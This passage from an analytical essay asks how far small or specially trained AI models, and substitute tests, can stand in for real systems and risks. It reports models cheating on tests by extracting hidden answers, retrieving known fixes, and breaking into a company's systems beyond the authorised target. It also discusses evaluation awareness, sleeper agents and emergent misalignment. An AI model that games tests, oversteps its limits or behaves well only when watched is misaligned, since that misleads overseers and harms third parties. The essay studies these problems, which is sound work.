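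The formula works as a key because it turns the small models' losses into a different loss for the large one. Suppose the floor is 2, and each hundredfold increase in computation halves the gap between a model's loss and the floor. If models that use 1, 100 and 10,000 units of computation have losses of 3, 2.5 and 2.25, a model that uses a million units will have a loss of 2.125. A researcher who leaves out the floor and fits a curve to the first two models will expect the loss to fall by a sixth with each hundredfold increase. They will predict a loss of 1.74 for the largest model, which no model could reach because it is below the floor.

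*Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) reports an error of this kind in real language models. A formula without a floor underestimated the loss of a 12-billion-parameter model by 0.50 nats. On a test of word prediction, adding the floor cut the average error for the larger models from 22 to 6 per cent in one series and from 22 to 10 per cent in another. The small models were the same with and without the floor, so the improvement came entirely from the key.

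With suitable keys, *InfoLaw* (2026) predicted loss to within 1 per cent for language models of up to 7 billion parameters. *Predict before you train* (2026) did the same for particle-physics models that used up to 113 times as much computation as any model in the fit.

Very small models can also support such predictions, but only after extensive tuning. Lourie, Cho and colleagues fitted a formula to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on one of 268 million. When they tried 4 combinations of training settings at each size, no pattern was visible, and with 16 it was too faint to estimate. The pattern was clear with 64 combinations, and the predictions became accurate with 256. They also warn against extrapolating much further. When they repeated the fit on fresh samples of runs, the curves agreed near the data but diverged at larger sizes because the estimates of the floor varied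 widely.

People usually care more about what a model can do than about its loss. OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve short programming problems, leaving out the 15 hardest. It grouped the rest by difficulty, and the predictions were good except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. But on a test called Hindsight Neglect, accuracy fell with size among the smaller models and then rose with GPT-4, so extending the earlier trend would have wrongly predicted a further fall.

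Later work suggests that this wasn't a rare exception. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined existing data on loss and test performance and found that a simple linear law fitted closely in only 39 per cent of cases. But *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) predicted test accuracy to within 3 percentage points on average. The two results are compatible because the second paper's predictions were for models with at most 6.7 times the computation of the models used for the fit, a far smaller gap than the one between GPT-4 and its proxies.

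### A less realistic proxy that works better

Developers also use small models to choose training data, by training one on each candidate dataset and recommending the dataset that gives the lowest loss. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that this can easily go wrong. In one comparison of two datasets, slightly increasing the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model, reversed the result.

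They explain the reversal with a single training step. If η is the learning rate, the step changes the loss by approximately

−η*A* + ½η²*B*,

where *A* measures how well the training data points the model towards lower loss on the test data, and *B* measures how sharply the loss curves along the way. With some invented numbers, say the first dataset has *A* = 1 and *B* = 20, and the second has *A* = 0.8 and *B* = 5.

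| Learning rate | Change in loss, first dataset | Change in loss, second dataset | Better dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.0090 | −0.0078 | First |
| 0.05 | −0.0250 | −0.0338 | Second |

At a small enough learning rate the second term hardly matters, so the ranking depends on *A* alone. Wang, Wu and colleagues therefore suggest training the small models with a learning rate far lower than usual. They tested this on 23 datasets, using proxies with 125 million parameters and a target with 1 billion, and tuned the target's settings separately for each dataset. At the usual learning rate, the proxy and target rankings differed greatly. At a rate at least thirty times lower, the correlation between them rose above 0.95.

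The slower run is less like the training of a real model, but it leads to sounder conclusions about which data to use. Like the studs on the shipbuilder's model, the change removes a surface likeness and improves the comparison. Someone who defends likeness can say, probably rightly, that the tiny learning rate isolates a feature the small and large models share, but a researcher who judged the proxy by how realistic its training looked would have picked the wrong one.

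A target with 1 billion parameters is small, so the experiment doesn't show whether the ranking holds for frontier models. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) finds that changes in training data generally affect small and large models similarly across a 175-fold difference in computation, but it also identifies settings in which a much smaller proxy fails. Lourie, Cho and colleagues point out that models with the same loss tend to have the same abilities only if their training data is the same, so the dataset that gives the lowest loss may not produce the most capable model.

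### A failure that most small models don't show

In 2025 Betley and colleagues reported that GPT-4o, after further training ("fine-tuning") on examples of insecure code, sometimes expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world when asked about unrelated things. They called this "emergent misalignment". The fine-tuned model is a natural organism in Ward's classification.

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) looked for the effect in GPT-4o and in 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters. They fine-tuned one copy of each open model on insecure code and another on secure code, and did this twice with different random seeds. Each copy completed 240 neutral sentences three times, and another AI model scored the completions from 0 to 10 for how well aligned they were. The secure copy serves as a control, since any fine-tuning can make a model behave somewhat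 worse. The table shows how many points lower the insecure copy scored.

| Model | Parameters | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |
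| Seven others | 4 to 120 billion | No effect | No effect |

Only two of the 12 open models showed the effect with both seeds. GPT-4o also showed it, so the finding holds in a production model, though one from 2024. Across the 13 models, the effect tended to be larger in bigger models, with a correlation of 0.67.

A researcher who had used an 8-billion-parameter model as a proxy for GPT-4o would have wrongly concluded that insecure code doesn't cause broad misalignment. Comparing several small models might not have helped. Schreiber and Goldstein cite an earlier study of models with 1 to 32 billion parameters in which the larger ones seemed slightly *less* misaligned, though this could have been chance. Size can't be the whole explanation, because the two DeepSeek models are equally large and only one showed the effect consistently. GPT-4o's size is also only an outside estimate.

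How natural this organism is depends on how companies fine-tune their models. The open models that became misaligned did so late, after learning 93 per cent of the coding task on average. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that developers can avoid the problem by stopping training early. They couldn't test this on GPT-4o because OpenAI doesn't give outsiders access to intermediate versions. However, reducing the learning rate to 3 per cent of its original value removed about three-quarters of the misalignment. If companies normally stop in time, the experiment supports a weaker conclusion about their models than it first seemed to.

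Fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code made it broadly misaligned, which is enough to show that such fine-tuning *can* have this effect on a language model. GPT-4o becomes a stand-in only when someone concludes that another company's model would react in the same way, and the results for the open models show how often that conclusion would be wrong.

### Models with a trait that researchers put there

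In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues trained "sleeper agents", language models with harmful behaviour that appeared only in response to a trigger and survived safety training. Researchers have since trained many other models to have particular traits. They often use these models to test methods for finding hidden behaviour, because they already know what the methods should find.

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, tested one such method on trait models with closely matched controls. They gave each of five 8-billion-parameter models a bad habit, such as flattering users or omitting warnings about danger. Each model showed its habit only when its instructions said that nobody would review its answers. Five control models received the same instructions and always behaved well. Ten standard attempts to trick the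 models into revealing a bad habit failed to distinguish the two groups.

The new method fine-tunes a model on blatant examples of a suspected habit but lets only a small, random share of its parameters change. A model that already has the habit should learn to show it openly with fewer changes than one that doesn't. When 5 per cent of the parameters could change, each of the five trait models showed its habit more strongly than its control did. The method also distinguished seven 14-billion-parameter trait models, built by other researchers, from the ordinary model they were based on.

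Kane and colleagues then tested for habits that nobody had deliberately put into the models. One open model, Qwen3.6-35B, sometimes claims to have run computer code when it hasn't. With 5 per cent of its trainable parameters free to change, it scored 64 per cent as high for this habit as it did with all of them free. For two habits it isn't known to have, lashing out in anger and recommending hard drugs, the figure was 0 per cent. The method also distinguished Gemma3-27b, which expresses apparent distress in long conversations, from two other open models that don't.

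This makes it more plausible that results from trait models carry over to models that acquired a trait on their own. But the researchers already knew about both habits, tested only a few, and didn't measure how often the method gives false alarms or misses. They also didn't try it on a commercial frontier model.

The way researchers instil a trait can also affect how easy it is to find. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, trained 61 models of about 1 billion parameters to have one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, and then applied tools meant to read a model's traits from its internal activity. The tools' success varied greatly with the training method, and no method consistently produced the models that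 were easiest to read. Models that had picked up the quirk during a realistic stage of general training were often harder to read than models that had received the usual separate fine-tuning. If natural traits resemble those learned in general training, tests on standard trait models overstate how well the tools work. However, all 61 models were far smaller than frontier models, and nobody has repeated the comparison at that scale.

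Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, are concerned with what else changes when researchers add a trait. Narrow training can leave a model repeating itself or unable to explain its answers. They list eleven earlier studies, all of which reported how often the trait appeared. None fully reported whether the model could still hold an ordinary conversation. Wang, Bau and Wallace want trait models to stay close to the original in knowledge, conversation and the naturalness of their outputs. One way to do this is to average the parameters of the two models:

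*W* = (1 − *q*)*W*<sub>original</sub> + *qW*<sub>trait</sub>

If *q* is 1, the trait and the damage both appear in full, and if *q* is 0, neither appears. At values in between, the trait is weaker than at 1, but the model resembles the original more closely.

They also re-examined 19 models from the *Lottery* collection with a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words. The tool worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76). So a trait model that has stayed close to the original in ability tends to be easier to read, while one that acquired its trait in a realistic way is often harder to read. Researchers who want a more realistic trait model therefore have to say which likeness they want, because that choice may make the tools look better or worse.

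### What does a proxy have to share with its target?

Some alignment researchers look for "structural proxies", which are failures in today's models that seem to come from the same process as a feared future failure, even if the two look quite different. For example, people can make an image model misclassify a picture by altering it so slightly that a human viewer hardly notices. This works because the model learned something other than what its developers wanted. A future system might learn the wrong values for the same reason, and if so, finding out why image models are hard to make robust could also teach us something about values.

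Those who favour this approach concede that it assumes some continuity between today's systems and future ones. More powerful systems may have problems that today's systems don't, and the next generation of AI may work on different principles. They think the approach gives better grounds for pessimism than for optimism. If nobody can solve the present problem, that is a reason to worry about the future one, but a solution that works today might not scale.

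Researchers can instead give up some resemblance to gain experimental control. Kane and colleagues' trait models differ from their controls only in the training that produced the bad habit, so if the two behave differently in the test, the habit is almost certainly the cause. When a failure occurs naturally, researchers seldom have a matched model without it and may not know what caused it. But no company trains a model to flatter users only when nobody is checking, so a well-supported conclusion about the trait models may have little bearing on the models companies release.

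These approaches suit different inferences. Structural proxies require an actual likeness between two processes, because a conclusion about the future system is sound only if the same process is at work there. A controlled experiment requires no likeness to a frontier system as long as the conclusion is about the models in the experiment, but anyone who extends the conclusion further needs a reason to expect some likeness. A third use is to suggest hypotheses for researchers to test elsewhere, such as that misalignment may appear late in fine-tuning. A proxy used this way can be worth building even if it turns out to be wrong about everything, like the pure conjectures in Contessa's reply to his critics.

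None of these uses requires the proxy to be partly faithful to represent its target. Wang, Bau and Wallace come closest to requiring this when they say that a model that has lost its general abilities is no longer informative about capable, naturally trained models. But they also call an undamaged organism a *better* model organism than a damaged one, which implies that the damaged one is a model organism too. Their criteria are therefore best read as advice about accuracy.

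Few philosophers seem to have applied theories of representation to AI models that stand in for other AI models. The closest papers are about language instead. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) discusses surrogative reasoning and cites Nguyen and Frigg, but its subject is what we can learn about human language from language models. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) cites Sullivan's paper on whether machine-learning models represent their targets. Safety researchers have developed their own vocabulary for the problem, drawing little on the philosophy of science.

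### When the target doesn't exist yet

The ocean liner in Nguyen and Frigg's example doesn't exist either when the shipbuilder tows the model. But the shipbuilder knows how long the ship will be, what shape its hull will have and how fast it must go. OpenAI was in a similar position when it predicted GPT-4's loss, since it had already started the training run and knew how much computation the run would use. In both cases, the people making the prediction know what would make it true and can soon check it.

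Researchers have no design for the system that a trait model of scheming is supposed to represent, only a description such as "a future model that hides its goals from its developers". For now, the trait model has no real target to be faithful or unfaithful to, just as a model of the ether has none.

That changes if a system that fits the description appears. Researchers can then apply their existing interpretation to it, and each conclusion will be true or false of that system. If two such systems appear, the trait model may be faithful to one but not the other. If none appears, perhaps because developers heeded the warning, nobody will be able to test the predictions.

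Researchers can avoid part of this difficulty by stating their conclusions as general claims, for instance that any model with a certain trait and a certain kind of training will behave in a certain way. Such a claim may cover some existing models, so researchers can test it before the system they are worried about arrives.

One such test is to pretend that an existing model hasn't been built. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) used models trained with less compute to predict how often the one trained with the most compute in a series would solve problems, then compared the forecast with the known result. The forecasts were useful as long as some of the predicting models had used at least about a hundredth of the target's compute. This gives researchers an idea of how far beyond the smaller models a key still works, but a key that passes every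 test on existing models can still fail on the next one. Someone who had tested for emergent misalignment only in models with up to 30 billion parameters would have had little reason to expect it to appear so consistently at 235 billion.

Ward suggests building several trait models in independent ways and checking whether they behave alike. If they do, the behaviour is less likely to be a by-product of one training method. Szablewski and colleagues ran what amounts to such a test, and their seven training methods gave such different results that researchers shouldn't rely on any one of them to predict how well a tool will read a future model. Agreement would have been more reassuring, but less so if all the models had started from the same original, because they might have shared its peculiarities.

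*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports 25 attempts to reproduce subliminal learning, a published effect in which one model passes a preference on to another through training data. The attempts covered five open models, and fewer than a fifth produced a measurable transfer, so the study dropped its plan to use the effect. An effect this hard to reproduce in current models is a weak basis for predictions about future ones.

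The most direct evidence will come from developers as they train new models. OpenAI registered some of its predictions about GPT-4's programming ability before training finished, and said it hoped the practice would become common. A developer could do the same with trait models by writing down, before the next large run, which behaviours it predicts from the proxies, how it will measure them and which results would count against the proxies. Outside researchers could then judge how well the proxies had predicted behaviour, if the developer also published its failed predictions.

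## Substitute tasks in place of real work and real risks

Researchers often can't observe the work or the danger they want to know about, even when they have the AI system itself. A company won't give a new model a year of its engineers' work just to test it, and nobody wants to let people try to make a dangerous virus to find out whether a model helps them. So researchers give the system a substitute task and draw conclusions from the result. The test is the vehicle, and the target is what the system does, or helps people do, outside the test.

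Suppose a model solves 80 per cent of the problems in a coding test. A software company might reason from this score in three steps:

1. The model can solve about 80 per cent of problems like the ones in the test.
2. It can therefore fix about 80 per cent of the bugs in our own software.
3. We should therefore let it fix bugs without an engineer checking the results.

The first step goes wrong if the test rejects correct answers, or if the model had already seen the answers. The second goes wrong if the company's bugs are harder than the test's, or if its bug reports are vaguer. The third may be a mistake even if the first two conclusions are true, because one failure in five may be too many. It also isn't a surrogative inference in Contessa's sense, because its conclusion is about what to do and depends on how bad a failure would be.

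Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability people use it to measure. External validity is the degree to which its results hold for other tasks, people and settings. The first step depends mainly on construct validity and the second mainly on external validity. Representation depends on neither, because by Contessa's definition the test represents the company's work on its own bugs as soon as the company interprets the score in terms of them, even if the score is misleading.

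### The same runs, three conclusions

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates how long skilled people take to do each task in a set of software tasks, then has a model attempt them. From the results, it works out the model's 50 per cent time horizon, which is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and caught it cheating more often than any public model it had tested in the same software setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

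An example with invented numbers shows why it matters how testers score these runs. A model attempts tasks of four different lengths, with ten attempts at each length.

| Task length | Honest successes | Cheating | Honest failures | Success rate, cheating fails | Success rate, cheating left out | Success rate, cheating passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 9 | 0 | 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
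| 4 hours | 7 | 1 | 2 | 70% | 78% | 80% |
| 16 hours | 4 | 4 | 2 | 40% | 67% | 80% |
| 64 hours | 1 | 7 | 2 | 10% | 33% | 80% |

If cheating counts as failure, the success rate falls to 50 per cent at a task length of about 10 hours (interpolating on a logarithmic scale). If the testers leave out the cheating runs, it falls to 50 per cent at about 32 hours, but this figure depends heavily on the three runs without cheating at 64 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate never falls to 50 per cent, so the horizon is longer than the longest task. METR's real results follow the same pattern.

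| Scoring of cheating | 50 per cent horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given; far outside the range METR considers reliable |

The upper end of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks.

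The scoring rule is part of the key, like the shipbuilder's rule for separating friction from waves. An employer who would throw away any work that broke the rules might want to count cheating as failure. But METR thinks that prompts and the wording of tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so the model might cheat more or less at the employer's office. Counting cheating as failure also treats a run in which the model took a shortcut as if it had tried the task honestly and failed. Counting cheating as success instead gives the model credit for stealing a hidden test, which takes skill but wouldn't help most customers who want a program written, because they have no such test.

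METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. Whichever rule is used, the runs are about GPT-5.6 Sol's ability to do software tasks, and one of the figures may be close to the truth. The failure is that there is no good justification for picking one.

METR still had to judge whether GPT-5.6 Sol was dangerous. It concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research, based on other test scores OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The time horizon played a larger part in METR's earlier report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, where an estimate of 2 hours 42 minutes (interval 75 to 350 minutes) accompanied the judgement that the model was a low-risk improvement on its predecessors. That estimate was imprecise, but it could still be useful because even the top of the interval was under six hours. OpenAI had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol before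 publication, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

Besides cheating, a lack of harder tasks can make estimates uncertain. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so its upper limit was difficult to find.

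A score can also depend on the harness, the software around the model. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzles in unfamiliar environments. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on it with a standard harness and 99.9 per cent with a specialised one. METR read one set of runs in three ways, but these two scores came from different runs. The model with each harness is in effect a different vehicle, and which is the better guide depends on the harness people will use.

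### Two audits of coding tests

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from public software projects. For each problem, the model receives a description of a fault and the code as it stood before anyone fixed it. The model must change the code so that it passes hidden tests. OpenAI created the set in 2024 by having three engineers independently review each of 1,699 problems and removing the bad ones.

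OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems. An earlier OpenAI model had failed to solve these consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each one, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4 per cent). Some tests were too narrow, such as one that required a function called `get_annotation`, a name the problem description never mentioned. Others were too broad, such as one that checked fixes for three separate faults when the description covered only one.

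These flaws make scores too low. If no model could honestly pass the 82 flawed problems, the highest honest score would be 83.6 per cent. The best reported score was already 80.9 per cent, up from 74.9 per cent six months earlier.

The audit also found a reason for scores to be too high. The problems and their solutions are public, and developers train models on public code. OpenAI had one model question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each problem, and found that all three could reproduce some solutions or details of the descriptions from memory. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Those problems account for 6.2 percentage points, about as much as the best score had risen in six months. Some of the 31 solutions may have been lucky guesses, but a rise of that size could have come entirely from memory.

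OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the test and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It then audited SWE-bench Pro too, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdraws the recommendation.

| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro (public part) |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | 500 | 731 |
| Problems that reviewers examined closely | 138 | 286 |
| Flawed problems | 82 | 200 (AI-assisted review) or 249 (engineers) |
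| Share of all problems | 16 per cent | 27 or 34 per cent |
| Best score OpenAI cites | 80.9 per cent | 80.3 per cent |

The first audit looked only at problems that a model had often failed, so it was likely to miss tests that were too easy to pass. The second audit found some of those as well. The best model scored 80.3 per cent, which means it passed about 587 problems. By the lower count of flaws, only 531 problems were sound, so the model must have passed at least 56 flawed ones, either because the tests were too lenient or because it had guessed or looked up what they required.

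Models seem to have commonly looked up the answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. Hyrax (2026), a software vendor's blog, describes a study by Cursor, which makes a coding tool and its own models. Cursor found that Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix rather than working it out in 63 per cent of its successes. When Cursor sealed off the histories and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 per cent.

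The score fell by only 14 points, although the retrieved fixes had accounted for about 55 points of the original. The model could therefore apparently solve about three-quarters of those problems without looking up the answer, though it may have solved some of them from memory. If the figures are right, they are evidence against treating every cheating run as a sign that the model couldn't have done the task.

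Both tests were always about programming ability, so it makes sense to say that they measured it badly. The audits found that they were inaccurate even as measures of that ability, before anyone reached the question of real software work. Trust in an inaccurate test can still be justified. Developers had good reason to trust SWE-bench Verified in 2024, since engineers had checked every problem, but they don't have good reason to quote a small improvement on it today.

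### From written questions to a laboratory

Written tests of biological knowledge are further removed from their target. Models now outperform experts on several of these tests, and governments and AI companies worry that a model could help a beginner acquire dangerous laboratory skills. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a real laboratory.

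The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use the internet without AI, and the other could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025, with their safety filters for biology switched off. Over eight weeks, participants worked on five tasks that together model how a laboratory makes a virus from a known genetic sequence. Staff gave no technical guidance, and the people who judged the results didn't know which group each participant was in.

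| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2 per cent) | 5 of 76 (6.6 per cent) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8 per cent | 55.3 per cent |

Neither difference was statistically significant. The group with AI did get further through the work, and for 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, more people in that group completed the step. In a pooled analysis of all the tasks, planned only after the trial, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

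The tests and the trial may differ because experts write the test questions. An expert can spot a bad answer and ask a better question, but a beginner often can't. Models frequently gave participants the wrong genetic sequences or reagents for one task. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching.

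The trial does not prove the written tests wrong. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to complete the core tasks, but there were only nine completions in total, which left the trial with roughly a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The models are also more than a year old, and participants had only four hours of training in using them.

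The written tests may accurately measure how well a model answers experts' questions. But the trial shows that a high score on them isn't enough to justify a claim about what beginners can do in the lab, so the second step is unjustified. Whether the claim is also false remains open, especially for newer models.

The trial is itself a substitute task. Participants didn't have to set up a laboratory or obtain their own materials, they made a virus that laboratories widely use as a harmless tool, and presumably none of them meant any harm. Nobody can ethically run an experiment to compare the trial with its real target.

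### Research without an automatic answer

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tried to make a test that was closer to another target, the work of AI researchers. In most tests of research ability, a model has to improve a number that a computer can check. Real research also involves choosing what to try, deciding what would count as an answer, and noticing when an approach has failed.

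Some developers have therefore submitted AI-written papers to conferences for anonymous review. But when NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on roughly a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many papers and mention only the ones that get in. If each bad paper had a 10 per cent chance of acceptance, a developer who submitted twenty would have an 88 per cent chance of getting at least one accepted.

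In what they call shadow evaluations, Kirgis and colleagues gave an AI agent the central question of an unpublished paper and had researchers who wrote that paper grade the result. They did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, \$3,000 of model use, and further computing power for experiments.

The authors rejected both results, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents had done all the engineering, including repairing faults in rented computers and running hundreds of experiments. But they abandoned promising ideas after small, weak tests, and when AI reviewers criticised their drafts, they added caveats instead of starting again. Both stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions failed in similar ways, though it used up its budget in just over two days.

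Before the experiments, twelve of the collaborators made predictions, and their median estimate of the chance of at least a weak acceptance was 30 per cent. Most of those who answered the question about engineering expected errors that the agents couldn't resolve, which turned out to be too pessimistic.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders had already answered the questions in their own way, and they knew that an AI had written the results. Several members of the core team disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. The agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance, which was correct both times, but a reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record.

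Newer results support the same conclusion. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November. Citing press coverage, Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) says that recent models can complete tasks that take people about a working week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months. But METR also included tasks that require judgement. Models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

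Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, goes further and argues that OpenAI's and Google's data on their own internal work show far shorter horizons than the charts suggest. This is the right kind of evidence because it comes from the target. But the comparison is imperfect, since employees choose which tasks to give a model and may judge success differently from METR. Even if Naam is right, METR's figures could be accurate for METR's tasks, and the error would lie in extending them to messier work.

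Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much progress at AI companies depends on open-ended research rather than on improving measurable results. If it depends mostly on the latter, the checkable tasks are the better proxy for forecasting AI progress, even though they leave out much of what researchers do.

### Tests that a system can recognise

Unlike a ship's hull, which meets the same resistance whether or not anyone is measuring it, an AI system may behave differently if something in its instructions or surroundings suggests a test. Researchers call a system's ability to recognise that it is being tested "evaluation awareness".

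A system can behave differently during a test without having a mind. In 2015, US regulators announced that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that recognised laboratory emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only during those tests. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The laboratory measurements were correct, but they were a very poor guide to the cars' emissions in traffic.

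Suppose a system recognises a share *r* of its tests. It breaks a rule at rate *a* when it recognises a test and at rate *b* when it doesn't. The rate that testers see is

*ra* + (1 − *r*)*b*.

If the system recognises 95 per cent of tests and always behaves well in those, but otherwise breaks the rule 40 per cent of the time, testers will see it break the rule in 2 per cent of tests. In real use the rate will be 40 per cent, provided the system never mistakes real work for a test. When *r* is close to 1, the result carries almost no information about *b*, and repeating the test doesn't help.

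Good results are hard to interpret when a model may have recognised that it was being tested. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Informed by the incident, OpenAI then built a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when its task is difficult or impossible. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. Astra may well be better behaved, but a model that had become better at recognising such tests could produce the same result. The incident also shows that a test can cause the harm it is meant to stand in for, since the break-in at Hugging Face was real.

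METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol often reasoned about being in an evaluation. METR found the model's open misbehaviour partly reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR could become more worried, since the model might have learned to avoid detection. A low rate of misbehaviour therefore supports different conclusions depending on what else the testers know. METR says that determining which conclusion is right would require deep access to a company's internal systems.

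Testers can't always keep a test secret, and sometimes they don't want to. Kirgis and colleagues told their agents how the graders would assess them, partly because they think concealment is becoming less effective with capable models. This also made the agents less likely to fail just because they had misunderstood the goal. Telling the agents is a sensible way to measure what a system can do, but a poor way to find out how it behaves when nobody is checking.

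A test can still be about a system's behaviour elsewhere even if the system knows it is being tested. That awareness can make the test inaccurate, and even when it doesn't, it gives us less reason to trust a good result.

### Present problems or constructed ones?

Safety researchers also need substitute tasks for risks that haven't arrived. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explains that a Google DeepMind team studying the inner workings of AI models now starts from a "North Star", an intermediate goal that would help advanced AI go well. The team measures its progress on a "proxy task" that researchers can test today. Examples of proxy tasks include working out the hidden goal of a specially trained model and predicting which change to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour. For exploration without a fixed task, Nanda recommends starting in a "robustly useful setting".

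One commenter on the post replies that every task is a proxy task if the worry is about future systems. Researchers can either study a present problem that resembles the future one or construct a problem, usually by training a model to have some trait. The commenter expects constructed problems to be more useful, because future systems will differ from today's in being expensive to evaluate, aware of their situation, and possibly scheming against the people who test them.

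The commenter's example is prefilling, in which a researcher writes the first words of a model's answer and lets the model continue, which can reveal things the model would otherwise withhold. Prefilling might work well today only because current models don't watch for it. To test this, researchers could teach a model about prefilling and see whether it still beats methods that examine the model's internal activity. An experiment on an ordinary model might give the opposite result.

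According to the reply, constructed models are acceptable for testing one narrow thing that researchers expect to see in future systems, but it is doubtful that discoveries made by freely exploring one would hold elsewhere. The reply recommends using a real model whenever one has a good version of the problem. The commenter largely agrees about exploration but still thinks people who develop methods should work more with constructed models.

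By the end, the two sides disagree less about which proxy is better than about what each is for. Exploring a constructed model may only reveal what its makers put there, while a method chosen by testing on an ordinary model may stop working once models learn to resist it. Both sides assume that either kind of task can be about future systems, so they disagree about accuracy and justification. The prefilling experiment would show what happens when a model knows about prefilling, but not whether future models will know about it or respond as the trained one did. Researchers can check whether each new model knows about it by prefilling its answers and seeing whether it notices.
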